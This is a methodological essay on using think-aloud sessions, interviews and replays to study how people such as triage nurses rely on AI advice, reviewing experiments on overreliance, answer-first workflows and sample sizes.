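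Questions with a tempting wrong answer resemble AI advice more closely, because people have to stop and check to get them right. *Tell Us What You Really Think* used a verbal test of this type and found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance compared with a control group. If speaking always made people more careful, they should have done better on these questions. But people taking such a test come up with the tempting answer themselves, and they already expect trick questions. A nurse who regularly gets mostly sound advice from an AI has less reason to be wary.

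Reliance can change even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose the AI is wrong on eight of the nurse's thirty letters, and talking cuts the rate at which she follows wrong advice from 60 to 50 percent. She then makes 0.8 fewer mistakes on average. If talking also raises the rate at which she rejects correct advice on the other 22 letters from 10 to 14 percent, she makes about 0.9 more. Her accuracy barely changes, so researchers who compared only accuracy would miss that her overreliance fell and her underreliance rose.

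Even if thinking aloud doesn't change how a nurse decides, she may leave out some of what influenced her, such as a vague unease about contradicting the AI. A silent control group can therefore show whether thinking aloud changes nurses' decisions, but not whether the nurses reported everything that led to them.

### What speaking might do to advice

Accepting an AI's answer is a shortcut, much like skipping the multiplication in the gambles task. A nurse who has to keep talking will probably comment on the advice, which requires her to consider it briefly. She may also want to show the researcher that she thinks for herself. Either would make her less likely to accept wrong advice, so a think-aloud study would understate overreliance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. The addition results suggest the opposite effect, though. If a letter is long and the nurse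 has to keep several findings in mind, talking could take up the attention she needs to check the AI, and she might defer to it more.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to speak or stay silent and then compared how often they followed AI advice. The nearest evidence comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), who came across the problem by accident in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, wrong a quarter of the time, gave its own answer with an explanation. For half the meals, the explanation was four photographs of similar plates, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

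In the online version, 65 people saw these explanations and worked in silence. Most preferred the ingredient lists (63 percent) and trusted them more (65 percent). In a separate laboratory study, 11 people did the same task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the photographs. If the true share preferring photographs were 37 percent, as in the online group, 8 or more out of 11 would do so only about 2 percent of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the groups differed in more than thinking aloud. The online group were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, while the laboratory group were mostly graduate students in their twenties who would be interviewed afterward.

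Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud affected the results by acting as a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature of a task that makes people stop and reason before they accept an answer. They had also run a version in which 183 people had to predict the AI's decision, which they couldn't do without studying the explanations. Those people preferred the photographs too. Designers of AI systems add cognitive forcing functions on purpose, for example by asking users for their own answer first.

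The study provides little evidence on whether speaking reduced overreliance. In the silent experiment, people shown wrong advice answered correctly 63 percent of the time when it came with photographs and 48 percent when it came with ingredient lists. The researchers don't report these rates for the people who spoke, but observed that those people followed wrong advice more often when it came with photographs, the reverse of the silent pattern. With 11 people, this could easily be noise. If the reversal is real, a designer who relied on the think-aloud sessions would pick the wrong explanation, even after comparing both designs under the same speaking conditions.

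Making people think more doesn't reliably reduce overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts online, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed. The first group accepted flawed work significantly less often than the second, but neither differed significantly from people who did no such exercise. So if thinking aloud does act as a forcing function, its effect may depend on what people happen to talk about.

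Ghosh and colleagues also had 12 other people think aloud while doing some of the same tasks. Comparing them with the silent participants can't show whether thinking aloud changed how people used the AI's advice, because the think-aloud group repeated two of the tasks under three conditions, with a researcher on a video call, and could remember an error from one round to the next.

### Telling the AI what one is thinking

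*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two board-game experiments in which people could chat with an AI assistant during one puzzle and then had to solve similar puzzles alone. The researchers labelled a message "thinking aloud" if it included some of the player's reasoning, such as "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities, diagonally". This differs from the think-aloud method because nobody asked the players to voice everything that came to mind, and they chose what to tell an assistant that would answer.

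In the first experiment, 139 people played the end of a Connect Four game. Those who later made at least two of three best moves on their own had included reasoning in a larger share of their messages than the others had. Li and colleagues then repeated the study with 111 people playing Othello, scoring each player by the number of discs they held at the end, out of 64. The share of messages with reasoning correlated +0.36 with later scores, and the share that asked for a solution correlated −0.22. During the assisted puzzle, however, asking for solutions correlated +0.38 with scores, as one would expect when the assistant knows the best move, and reasoning made no visible difference.

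The players decided for themselves what to write to the AI, so the correlation between explaining one's thinking and playing better afterwards may not mean that explaining keeps one's skills sharp. People who enjoy working out a position may do both. Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in skill by adjusting for whether each player's first move, made before the assistant was available, was the best one, how confident the player was in it, and how skilled the players thought they were. The correlation remained. But these three rough measures can't capture every relevant difference between players, and as Li and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out a general tendency to engage with the board.

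When a message contained reasoning, the assistant was less likely to give the best move and more likely to ask a question back. The researchers confirmed part of this by rewriting real messages and running them through the assistant again. Asking directly for the next move made a direct answer more likely. So even if the conversations helped, the benefit might have come from the assistant's questions rather than from putting thoughts into words. Someone thinking aloud beside a screen that shows only "urgent" would not get those questions.

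The experiments also can't show whether reasoning protects people from bad advice. Li and colleagues gave the assistant the best move on every turn to keep the quality of help constant, so players had little or no wrong advice to resist. To test the causal claim, researchers would need to randomly assign some players to write out their reasoning, and to test overreliance they would also need an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

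### The missing experiment

To test whether thinking aloud changes reliance, researchers could randomly assign nurses to speak or stay silent, show both groups the same letters and advice, and count how often each group follows the AI when it is wrong. The silent group should have the same recording equipment and the same researcher in the room, so that an effect of being watched isn't mistaken for an effect of talking. Having each nurse do half the letters aloud and half in silence would require fewer nurses, but a nurse who has spent fifteen letters commenting on the AI may keep scrutinising it once she falls silent.

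The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose silent nurses follow wrong advice 60 percent of the time and speaking nurses 50 percent. If each nurse sees a single letter with wrong advice, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula becomes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 nurses per group.

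Showing each nurse several letters with wrong advice brings the number down, though less than one might hope, because a nurse who defers once will probably defer again. Statisticians describe this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, which here is the share of the variation in following wrong advice that comes from lasting differences between people. With m such letters per nurse and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the number of nurses becomes

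n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

For eight letters and a correlation of 0.2, this is 385 × 2.4 / 8, or about 116 nurses per group. The number of nurses needed depends heavily on the correlation, and 0.2 is an assumption that researchers would have to check in a pilot study.

| Letters with wrong advice, per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 385 |
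| 4 | 125 | 154 | 212 |
| 8 | 82 | 116 | 183 |
| 16 | 61 | 97 | 169 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the study needs more than 76 nurses per group, however many letters each nurse reads. Only letters with wrong advice count towards m. If eight of thirty letters had wrong advice, the AI would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and nurses might notice and stop trusting it. If the AI were wrong on one letter in ten, each nurse would have to read eighty letters to encounter eight errors.

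A typical think-aloud study has about 25 participants, and the two with AI advice described above had 11 and 12. Even with 25 people in each of two groups, and eight letters with wrong advice per person, researchers would have about a one in four chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent. They could reliably detect only much larger differences, of around 21 percentage points. Adding silent participants helps up to a point and takes little extra work, since researchers can count their decisions from a log without transcribing anything. But with only 25 people thinking aloud, the smallest reliably detectable difference would still be about 15 points, no matter how many silent participants were added.

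A small study that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that thinking aloud is harmless. In *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026), researchers tracked people's eyes as they judged what data showed, and found no significant difference in gaze or written justifications between the conditions with and without think-aloud. They warned that the sample was too small to put much weight on this result. This caution also applies, though less strongly, to the full experiment with 116 nurses per group. If it found the same rate of overreliance in both groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would still run from about 7 percentage points lower among nurses who thought aloud to 7 points higher.

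## Planning the session and the interview

Few researchers can recruit the 232 nurses such an experiment would need. Most will run a couple of dozen think-aloud sessions without knowing how much thinking aloud affects reliance. What they learn will depend on choices they make before the first session: when each nurse commits to an answer, which letters she reads, what they tell her about thinking aloud, and what they ask her afterwards.

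### When the nurse commits to an answer

The nurse in the example marks each letter before she sees the AI's advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this a human-first workflow, unlike an AI-first one, where the advice is on the screen from the start. Its review of earlier experiments suggests that people work faster and feel more confident when the advice comes first, and follow wrong advice less often when they answer first. But experts who answer first may make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

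*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60 percent with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first.

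With so few people, that difference is weak evidence (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test), but another comparison supports it. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25 and 40 percent. The AI was almost equally confident on either side of the threshold, so the larger jump probably came from seeing the red triangle early.

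The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, equivalent to about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's. This is a practical problem for a think-aloud study, which needs people to switch answers while talking. If nurses switched in about 5 percent of disagreements, and the AI disagreed with each nurse on eight of thirty letters, 25 nurses would produce about ten switches.

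Having participants answer before they see the AI's advice still suits most think-aloud studies better. The log then contains a first choice to compare with the final one, and the transcript contains some reasoning that the advice can't have influenced. Answering first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists either, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

The main drawback of asking people to answer before they see the advice is that it makes them engage with the case. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, wanted this effect. They had 400 people online answer logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then showed them advice from a language model and let them answer again. They wanted to imitate a student who tries a problem before turning to a chatbot, and they worried that paid participants with no stake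 in the task would otherwise accept the advice too readily. But a nurse whose triage software displays its advice as soon as she opens a letter may well accept it too readily, as Bo and colleagues feared their participants would. Researchers studying such software should show the advice immediately, or warn readers that an answer-first study may understate overreliance.

A third option is to have the nurse read the letters twice. She reads them all without the AI, then reads them again a few weeks later with the advice in view from the start. This records her own answer to every letter without making her commit to one just before she sees the advice. She may remember some letters, though, and she will change some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. To measure how often that happens, researchers can withhold the advice on a random third of the letters in the second pass. Suppose nurses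 reverse 25 percent of their answers when they see that the AI disagrees, and 10 percent when the AI disagrees but its advice is withheld. The advice then accounts for about 15 percentage points. If the nurses think aloud throughout the second pass, the comparison also controls for any general effect of talking, but not for any effect talking has on how they treat advice.

### Which letters, and how many mistakes

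Letters on which the nurse and the AI disagree are the most informative, so researchers tend to pick hard ones. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately included many X-rays on which earlier experts had disagreed. Choosing hard cases makes effects easier to detect, but it also exaggerates them. On the findings that usually divide radiologists, participants who saw the AI's flags from the start reported a flagged finding 73 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who answered before seeing the flags. On the remaining findings there was almost no difference.

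In hard cases, it is also less certain whether the AI is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of radiologists had reported it, so a person counted as following wrong advice may have agreed with a sizeable minority of experts. In a triage study, it would be safer to count overreliance only in letters that have a clear right answer. Disputed letters are still useful for the transcripts, because they give nurses more to weigh up.

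The accuracy that participants experience can differ from the accuracy that researchers report. In the X-ray study, the AI was right on 94 percent of findings, but most findings were absent from most X-rays, so most of its correct answers were routine negatives. Only 52 percent of its red triangles marked something the panel had found, so a radiologist who paid attention mainly to the triangles could reasonably have concluded that the AI was wrong about half the time. Similarly, if few letters are urgent, nurses may judge a triage AI by its urgent calls alone.

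A study with eight wrong answers in thirty letters gives nurses an unusually unreliable AI, and most nurses will see a mistake early, which adds to the problem. If the letters are in random order, 82 percent of nurses will see at least one mistake in their first five letters, compared with 43 percent if only three of the thirty answers are wrong.

Early experience with the AI may matter a good deal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking its work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. Another had caught an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said the failure "snapped me out of it". These are recollections, but they suggest that a mistake on letter 3 could affect how a nurse handles the next 27.

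One solution is to give every nurse the same ten letters first, all with correct advice, and then spread the mistakes over the remaining letters, in positions that vary from nurse to nurse. This deliberately builds trust, which is reasonable if the study is meant to represent nurses who have used the system for months. Bo and colleagues drew good or bad advice at random for each question, so some people could receive mostly good advice and others mostly bad. That matters less with their four questions than it would with thirty letters, where nurses would have time to form different opinions of the AI.

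Researchers also have to choose what kind of mistakes to include. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. People readily spotted the faults that made the checks fail, but often missed the others while feeling highly confident. In triage, calling crushing chest pain routine would be an obvious mistake, while overlooking a line about smoking would be harder to notice. A study with only obvious mistakes will probably find little overreliance.

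### Instructions, practice and reminders

The instructions should ask the nurse to "keep talking" and never to "explain to me why", since a request for reasons adds new thinking. A script could be as short as this:

> Please say aloud whatever goes through your mind as you work on each letter. Half-finished thoughts are fine. You don't have to explain anything to me. Work at your usual pace, as if you were alone. If you're quiet for a while, I'll ask you to keep talking.

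The script deliberately does not mention the AI. If the researcher adds "and tell me what you make of the advice", the nurse will have to form an opinion about every piece of advice, even advice she would have accepted at a glance. Asking clinicians to talk as if a trainee were shadowing them, as researchers did in the sepsis work described later, also encourages them to explain.

Practice can begin with a multiplication problem, such as Ericsson and Simon's 24 × 36, and continue with two or three letters from outside the main set. While working on these letters, the nurse learns how the screen works, and the researcher can correct her if she starts lecturing instead of thinking aloud. The AI's advice on the practice letters should be the same for every nurse, since each begins forming her impression of the AI there.

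Once the real letters begin, the researcher should say as little as possible. "Please keep talking" is a good reminder because it doesn't refer to anything on the screen. Even "okay" may sound like approval if it comes just after the nurse accepts the AI's advice.

People who use think-aloud professionally rarely work this way. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports a 2018 survey of 197 usability professionals, of whom 169 used the method. Of those 169, 61 percent almost never held a practice session, and 78 percent prompted participants with questions during the task. Only 7 percent asked solely for the thoughts that came naturally to mind. Most also asked people to voice their feelings (80 percent) and their feedback (70 percent), and a third asked for design recommendations. The survey went out through professional associations and social media, so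 the exact percentages may not apply to the whole profession, but recruitment alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities.

These habits make sense for someone looking for faults in a website, because a confusing menu is still confusing if a participant notices it only when prompted by a question. But a question that prompts a nurse to notice that the AI is wrong changes the behaviour under study. *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing* cites research by Olmsted-Hawala and colleagues, who argued that asking participants about different parts of a website as they use it can improve their performance and satisfaction. Nurses questioned in the same way may use the AI better, and like it more, than they would on a normal shift.

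Academic researchers also depart from the theory, sometimes for good reasons. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves. Some of the procedure was strict, as players had to complete a practice game while thinking aloud before they could start, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. But the instructions also said, "We care primarily about how detailed your think-aloud explanation is", and added that speed mattered less and that players would be paid for extra time.

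Liu and colleagues wanted to know what players understood at each point, and detailed speech helps with that. A nurse given the same instructions would have good reason to comment on every piece of advice and spend longer on it than usual, which could hide the quick acceptance that researchers studying reliance are looking for. Their ten-second reminder may also be too quick for triage. If the nurse had been silently rereading the letter during her nineteen seconds, the reminder would have interrupted her halfway through. Researchers can use pilot sessions to find a delay that rarely interrupts anyone.

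Even with the reminders, players left a lot unsaid. Some marked a discovery with only an exclamation, so the researchers had to use their next moves to infer what they had understood. The published dataset contains 144 completed games from 64 people and excludes games that players abandoned or didn't finish in time. In the completed games, players corrected 11 of 15 mistaken beliefs about the rules. Players who never corrected a mistaken belief may have been less likely to finish, so corrections are probably more common in the dataset than they were across all games. Reliance researchers should keep the sessions that went badly, because these may contain most of the overreliance.

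### What an interview can add

Interviews are good for learning people's general rules for relying on AI. Dissanayake and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees said they checked important work more closely, and checked less when they were in a hurry or after the AI had been right several times. They also described things that a laboratory session would have missed. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another felt that relying on AI was making their programming skills rusty. A triage nurse might likewise explain that her hospital questions anyone who overrides the software, or that a doctor will see the letter anyway.

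But people can only describe the lapses they know about. Several interviewees realised they weren't checking properly only when something went visibly wrong, such as the citation to a non-existent article. The programmers who confidently missed silent faults in the main experiment didn't know they had missed them, so an interview would not have revealed their mistakes unless the interviewer had pointed them out.

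An interview is also a poor way to find out why the nurse handled letter 7 as she did. "I check the cardiac ones carefully" is a useful claim about her habits, but she may not have followed that habit on that letter.

The order of the questions affects the answers. A researcher might start with "How did you go about the letters?" to see whether the nurse brings up the AI on her own. "What part did the advice play, if any?" can come next, followed by questions about how an ordinary shift would differ. The last question should be what she thought the study was about. If she guessed that the researchers were counting her mistakes, she may have been unusually wary of the AI.

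Asking the nurse "Did you notice the warning?" produces weak evidence. In *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud*, Hyrskykari, Ovaska and colleagues describe research by Johansen and Hansen, who found that people generally remember which parts of a web page they looked at, though not always in what order, and may not remember seeing a logo they had looked at. The nurse may therefore have seen the warning even if she answers no. If she answers yes, that may be no better as evidence, because the question tells her that there was a warning.

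Participants may also be polite about a system if they think the interviewer built it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared the researchers' own programming assistant with Claude Code, a commercial one, and renamed the two "Assistant-1" and "Assistant-2" to reduce this bias. The participants used AI programming agents at least a few times a week, so some may have recognised Claude Code anyway. It also helps if the interviewer had no part in building the system and can say so. Asking "When did it get in your way?" makes it easier for participants to criticise the system than asking "Did you find it helpful?"

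### Replaying the session

To ask about letter 7 specifically, a researcher can use cued recall by showing the nurse a replay of it, so she doesn't have to remember which letter it was or when the advice appeared.

People usually say more when they watch a replay. In the circuit-troubleshooting study described earlier, van Gog and colleagues had all 26 participants think aloud, recall with a replay (cued recall), and recall without one. Thinking aloud and cued recall both produced more information than recall without a replay, except that cued recall didn't produce more about why people had taken an action, and thinking aloud didn't produce more comments on their own thinking. In *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026), 26 students also reported the most when they watched a replay overlaid with their own gaze. Hyrskykari and colleagues found that people said more during a gaze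 replay than while thinking aloud, and talked more about their thoughts and less about what they were clicking.

The extra information may not have been true, and in the experiment by Russo and colleagues, people who saw the problems again appear to have made some of it up. By contrast, a study by Guan and colleagues, cited by Hyrskykari and colleagues, compared people's retrospective accounts with recordings of their eye movements and found that the accounts matched what they had attended to, with little sign of invention. But eye movements can't confirm what someone concluded from what they saw.

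Researchers disagree about whether gaze is worth adding to a replay. In *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing*, 24 people commented on recordings of themselves using two websites, once with their gaze overlaid and once without. On one website, 45 percent of the problems were found only with the gaze overlay and 27 percent only without it, and the figures for the other website were similar. However, the moving gaze marker could distract participants, and their silences were longer with the overlay. An earlier experiment by Elling and colleagues found no difference in the number or type of problems. For triage, the overlay's main use is to show whether the nurse returned to the letter after seeing the advice. If she thinks aloud while the equipment records her gaze, speaking may affect where she looks. For that reason, *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets*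 had each participant do one task aloud and another in silence.

Replaying all thirty letters would at least double the length of the session, so the researcher has to choose some. The researcher might set a rule in advance, such as replaying two letters on which the nurse switched, two on which she rejected the advice and two on which she and the AI agreed. If the researcher replays only her mistakes, she will soon notice and start defending herself.

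For each letter, the researcher can pause the replay just after the advice appears and ask the participant, "What was going through your mind here?" Her final answer should stay hidden, because she could use it to work out a reason that fits. Before the replay continues, the researcher can also ask what she did next. If she gets her choice wrong, her account of that letter deserves little weight. A correct answer is less informative, because she may have reread the letter and reached the same conclusion.

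### Programmers who labelled their own replays

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used replays to find out what programmers were doing between logged events. Each of 21 programmers spent up to 20 minutes on a task with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that at the time suggested code as they typed. Within minutes of finishing, they watched a recording of their session, cut into short segments wherever Copilot had shown a suggestion or they had responded to one. They labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion, but could also type their own label or choose "IDK" (I don't know). They labelled an average of 149 segments each.

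The most revealing label was "Deferring Thought For Later", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to check it later. The programmers used it 61 times. They later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18 percent of those they had verified first. When Mozannar and colleagues included checking done after acceptance, the average time spent verifying a deferred suggestion rose from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds. A log of acceptances alone would have made the programmers look much more careless than they were. Similarly, a nurse who clicks "urgent" to come back to the letter later hasn't yet relied on the AI in any lasting way.

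It's harder to know how accurate the labels were. The programmers pressed the "IDK" button 353 times, but two people whose recordings were unclear accounted for 244 of these, and most of the others involved unclear video or very short segments. So the programmers seem to have hardly ever said that they couldn't remember what they had been thinking. They may have remembered well, since the sessions were short and recent, or they may have watched each clip and picked whichever label seemed to fit. "Deferring thought" is also a more flattering label than "not thinking", though in about half of the cases they gave that label, they verified the code next.

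Later researchers reused the labels in different ways. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) proposes having programmers label their replays straight after a task and comparing the labels with physiological measurements. For *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), the researchers labelled recordings themselves and added labels for activities such as following an AI agent's progress. Recording methods have also had to change, because a single request to a modern agent can affect many files. *RECAP* (2026), a platform for capturing and replaying programming sessions, therefore stores conversations with the AI alongside a detailed history of code changes.

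*TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked participants' labels against experts' labels, which the original study did not do. Thirteen people labelled replays of their own Python sessions, and experts in computing education independently labelled six of the same sessions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.79 overall and 0.93 for writing code. It was only 0.50 to 0.64 for most kinds of thinking, such as studying an error message or an AI's reply.

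The high figure for writing code is weak evidence about memory, since anyone watching the replay can see someone typing. Only the learners could know whether they were thinking, and the experts often disagreed with them about that. The learners may have remembered something the experts couldn't see, or they may have guessed, and six sessions of labels aren't enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to a nurse who watches her own replay and says that she was checking the advice.

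### Faults and how they show

Some faults in a session leave signs in the recording or the log. Hyrskykari and colleagues warn that people may say what they think the tester wants to hear, and may make their actions sound more systematic than they were. None of the signs is conclusive, because a careful nurse who gives orderly reasons may really have had them, and a silent one may have been reading. But researchers can look for the signs during pilot sessions, while there is still time to change the script.

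| Fault | How it shows in the data | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Leading probes | The nurse mentions the advice mainly after the researcher speaks, and takes longer over the next few letters | Transcribe the researcher's words too, and reanalyse the decisions without the letters that followed a question |
| Silence | Answers continue in the log while the recording is quiet, often on the hardest letters or near the end | Report how many decisions have no speech, and don't treat silence as proof that she ignored the advice |
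| Tidy reasons | Full sentences with "because", similar wording from letter to letter, and facts she mentions only after she has chosen | Separate what she said before her final choice from what she said after it |
| Politeness towards the researcher's system | Praise in the interview from someone who rejected most of the advice, or criticism that she turns into an apology ("I probably used it wrong") | Give the system a neutral name, use an interviewer who didn't build it, and compare her praise with the log |
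| Too many early mistakes by the AI | Nurses who saw a mistake in the first few letters reject more good advice later | Start everyone with the same letters, and vary where the later mistakes fall |

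## Teammates that act or talk during the task

Thinking aloud is easiest when the screen doesn't change until the user acts. Suppose the hospital gives the nurse a system that files letters automatically. It opens one every ten seconds, labels it urgent or routine, and moves on unless she presses a key to stop it. She can also speak to it, with commands like "hold that one" or "show me the last cardiac referral". By the end of the session, it has filed thirty letters and she has stopped two.

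At this pace, the time it takes to speak matters more. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared people's speech with a computer record of the information they looked up. Speaking affected how long they took, but not what they looked up or how accurately they judged. The effect on time does little harm when a letter stays on the screen until the nurse has finished, but if the letters keep moving, a nurse who slows down reads less of each one.

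Speaking can also affect how well people perform when a system keeps changing. In *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*, McGeorge and Burton found that people controlled a simulated system significantly better when they voiced their reasoning. Experiments with other moving simulations have found the opposite, so researchers can't assume the effect is small or predict its direction.

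The nurse now also needs her voice to run the system. If she mutters "no, hold on" while thinking, the system may stop a letter, and she will soon learn not to say such things aloud.

The 28 letters she let through are the hardest to interpret. She may have read a letter and agreed with the label, read it and missed a problem, or been looking at something else. In each case the log shows only a filed letter and no key press. She is also unlikely to say "I'm not stopping this one", because people seldom comment on things they didn't do, even when doing nothing means relying on the AI.

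### What players say and what they do

In an early think-aloud study of an AI partner, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had people play Passcode, a turn-based game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses a secret word. Their AI, WordBot, was a neural network trained on word associations and then on the game itself. Its hints could be puzzling. For "paris", it gave "city", "usa" and "plant".

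Eleven people from IBM played ten games each, alone or in pairs, and thought aloud about their own strategy and WordBot's. The researchers sorted 100 relevant remarks into ten themes. The most common, at 18 percent, was confusion or distrust after an unexpected move, as in "Wait so we have 'chill' and 'hectic'. I'm confused." Another 16 percent were attempts to find a pattern in the hints or guesses. Some players blamed WordBot at once for a bad hint, while others kept trying to make sense of it.

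A hundred remarks averages fewer than two per game, although a game could run to ten guesses. Players made most of their moves without saying anything the researchers could use, even though they had no time pressure and had been told to talk about the AI's strategy.

The researchers then wrote a survey based on these themes. In an online study, 89 people played 5 or 10 rounds as the guesser and then took the survey. The less successful half of players believed more strongly than the better half that WordBot adjusted its hints after wrong guesses (an average rating of 4.6 against 3.9), remembered earlier games (4.4 against 3.6), and often gave opposites as hints (4.6 against 3.5). In fact, WordBot rarely adjusted its hints, remembered nothing from earlier rounds, and gave opposites 11 percent of the time. People who played 10 rounds answered no differently from those who played 5. The better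 players may have won because they understood WordBot, or their wins may have given them clearer evidence of how it worked.

These particular beliefs are now mostly of historical interest, because current chatbots usually do take account of earlier messages. The sequence of methods is still useful, because a few people thinking aloud can reveal which beliefs exist, and a survey can then show how common they are. But neither part of the study measured reliance. A guesser has only the hints, so she has to rely on WordBot in every round, whatever she thinks of it.

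Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, argued that researchers should look for players' beliefs about AI in how they play. People are often unaware of their assumptions about a system, so thinking aloud will miss some of them. Their example was Hey Robot, a party game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a given word without saying it themselves. A player whose word was "flying" asked how a bird travels. In later rounds, players packed their questions with terms that a search engine might recognise, such as asking which film Richard Attenborough was in during the '90s to get "Jurassic Park". Villareale and Zhu took this as a sign that the players had come to believe the speaker was picking out keywords.

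The questions show when the players changed their approach, which few of them would have announced. They are weaker evidence of what the players believed. A player might ask about Attenborough because she thinks the speaker looks for keywords, because a similar question just worked for someone else, or because he was the first person she thought of. The study was preliminary. The players also discussed their failures between rounds, which gave the researchers evidence beyond the questions.

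In a later study, *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022) had ten pairs play a drawing game against an AI. One player had 30 seconds to draw a word so that the other could guess it before the AI did. The researchers lined up each drawing, the AI's guesses and the result with what the pair said during play and in an interview after each of three matches. The AI was an opponent rather than a teammate, but the pace was close to that of real joint action, and playing in pairs gave people a reason to talk.

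The interviews were particularly helpful for showing how the players' beliefs had developed. In one pair, a player decided that the AI was narrowing its guesses according to its confidence, while the other said "Same answer as last time". They had played the same rounds together, so the results alone could hardly have revealed the disagreement. The researchers also asked pairs to give up any strategy that seemed to be working, to keep them experimenting. A reliance study should avoid this, because it disrupts the settled habits that researchers want to observe.

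### When nobody steps in

Researchers can record when people don't check an AI's output by asking them to choose whether to check it. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026), children played a game in which an AI gave a wrong explanation, and the game then asked them to accept it, look for evidence or question it. Of the 11 children with usable sessions, five questioned the AI, three looked for evidence, one accepted the explanation and two made no choice. However, the options also show children that checking is possible and perhaps wise, so some who chose to check might have accepted the explanation if the game had simply carried on.

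In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) did not require people to direct the AI. In a simulated surveillance mission, 60 people each flew one aircraft while an AI flew another. They had four rounds of four minutes to identify targets and weapons, and had to risk damage to identify the weapons. The AI could set its own priorities (Auto mode), follow priorities that the person set, or follow direct orders about where to fly. Beforehand, 20 people read a six-page description of the AI, 20 practised with it, and 20 learned only the basics.

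The researchers paused the game every minute, 12 times per person, to ask where the two aircraft were and how much health each had left. After the last round, people filled in a survey about trust and workload, took a short quiz on how the AI would behave, and gave an interview. The log recorded which mode the AI was in and which aircraft had identified each target.

Some people never gave the AI a command, while seven others gave it so many that they neglected their own aircraft. How much people controlled the AI had no significant effect on the score, so the results reveal little about whether leaving it alone was wise.

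If a log shows no commands, the player may have trusted the AI, been too busy to think about it, or forgotten how to command it. Pausing the task to ask where the AI is and how damaged it is can help separate these explanations. A player who knows has probably been watching the AI and chosen to leave it alone, while one who has no idea has hardly been supervising it. Bowers and colleagues used the answers to compare the three groups, which scored about the same, but a reliance study could compare each player's answers with her commands.

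In interviews, six people who hadn't practised with the AI said they had hesitated to use Auto mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during the mission. The log could show that they avoided Auto, but it could look the same if they had tried to work out what Auto would do and decided they could do better.

The pauses may have changed what people did. Someone who expects a question about the AI's health every minute has a reason to monitor it, and each pause also gives them time to reconsider their strategy. A study that uses pauses should therefore include some rounds without pauses and check whether people step in equally often.

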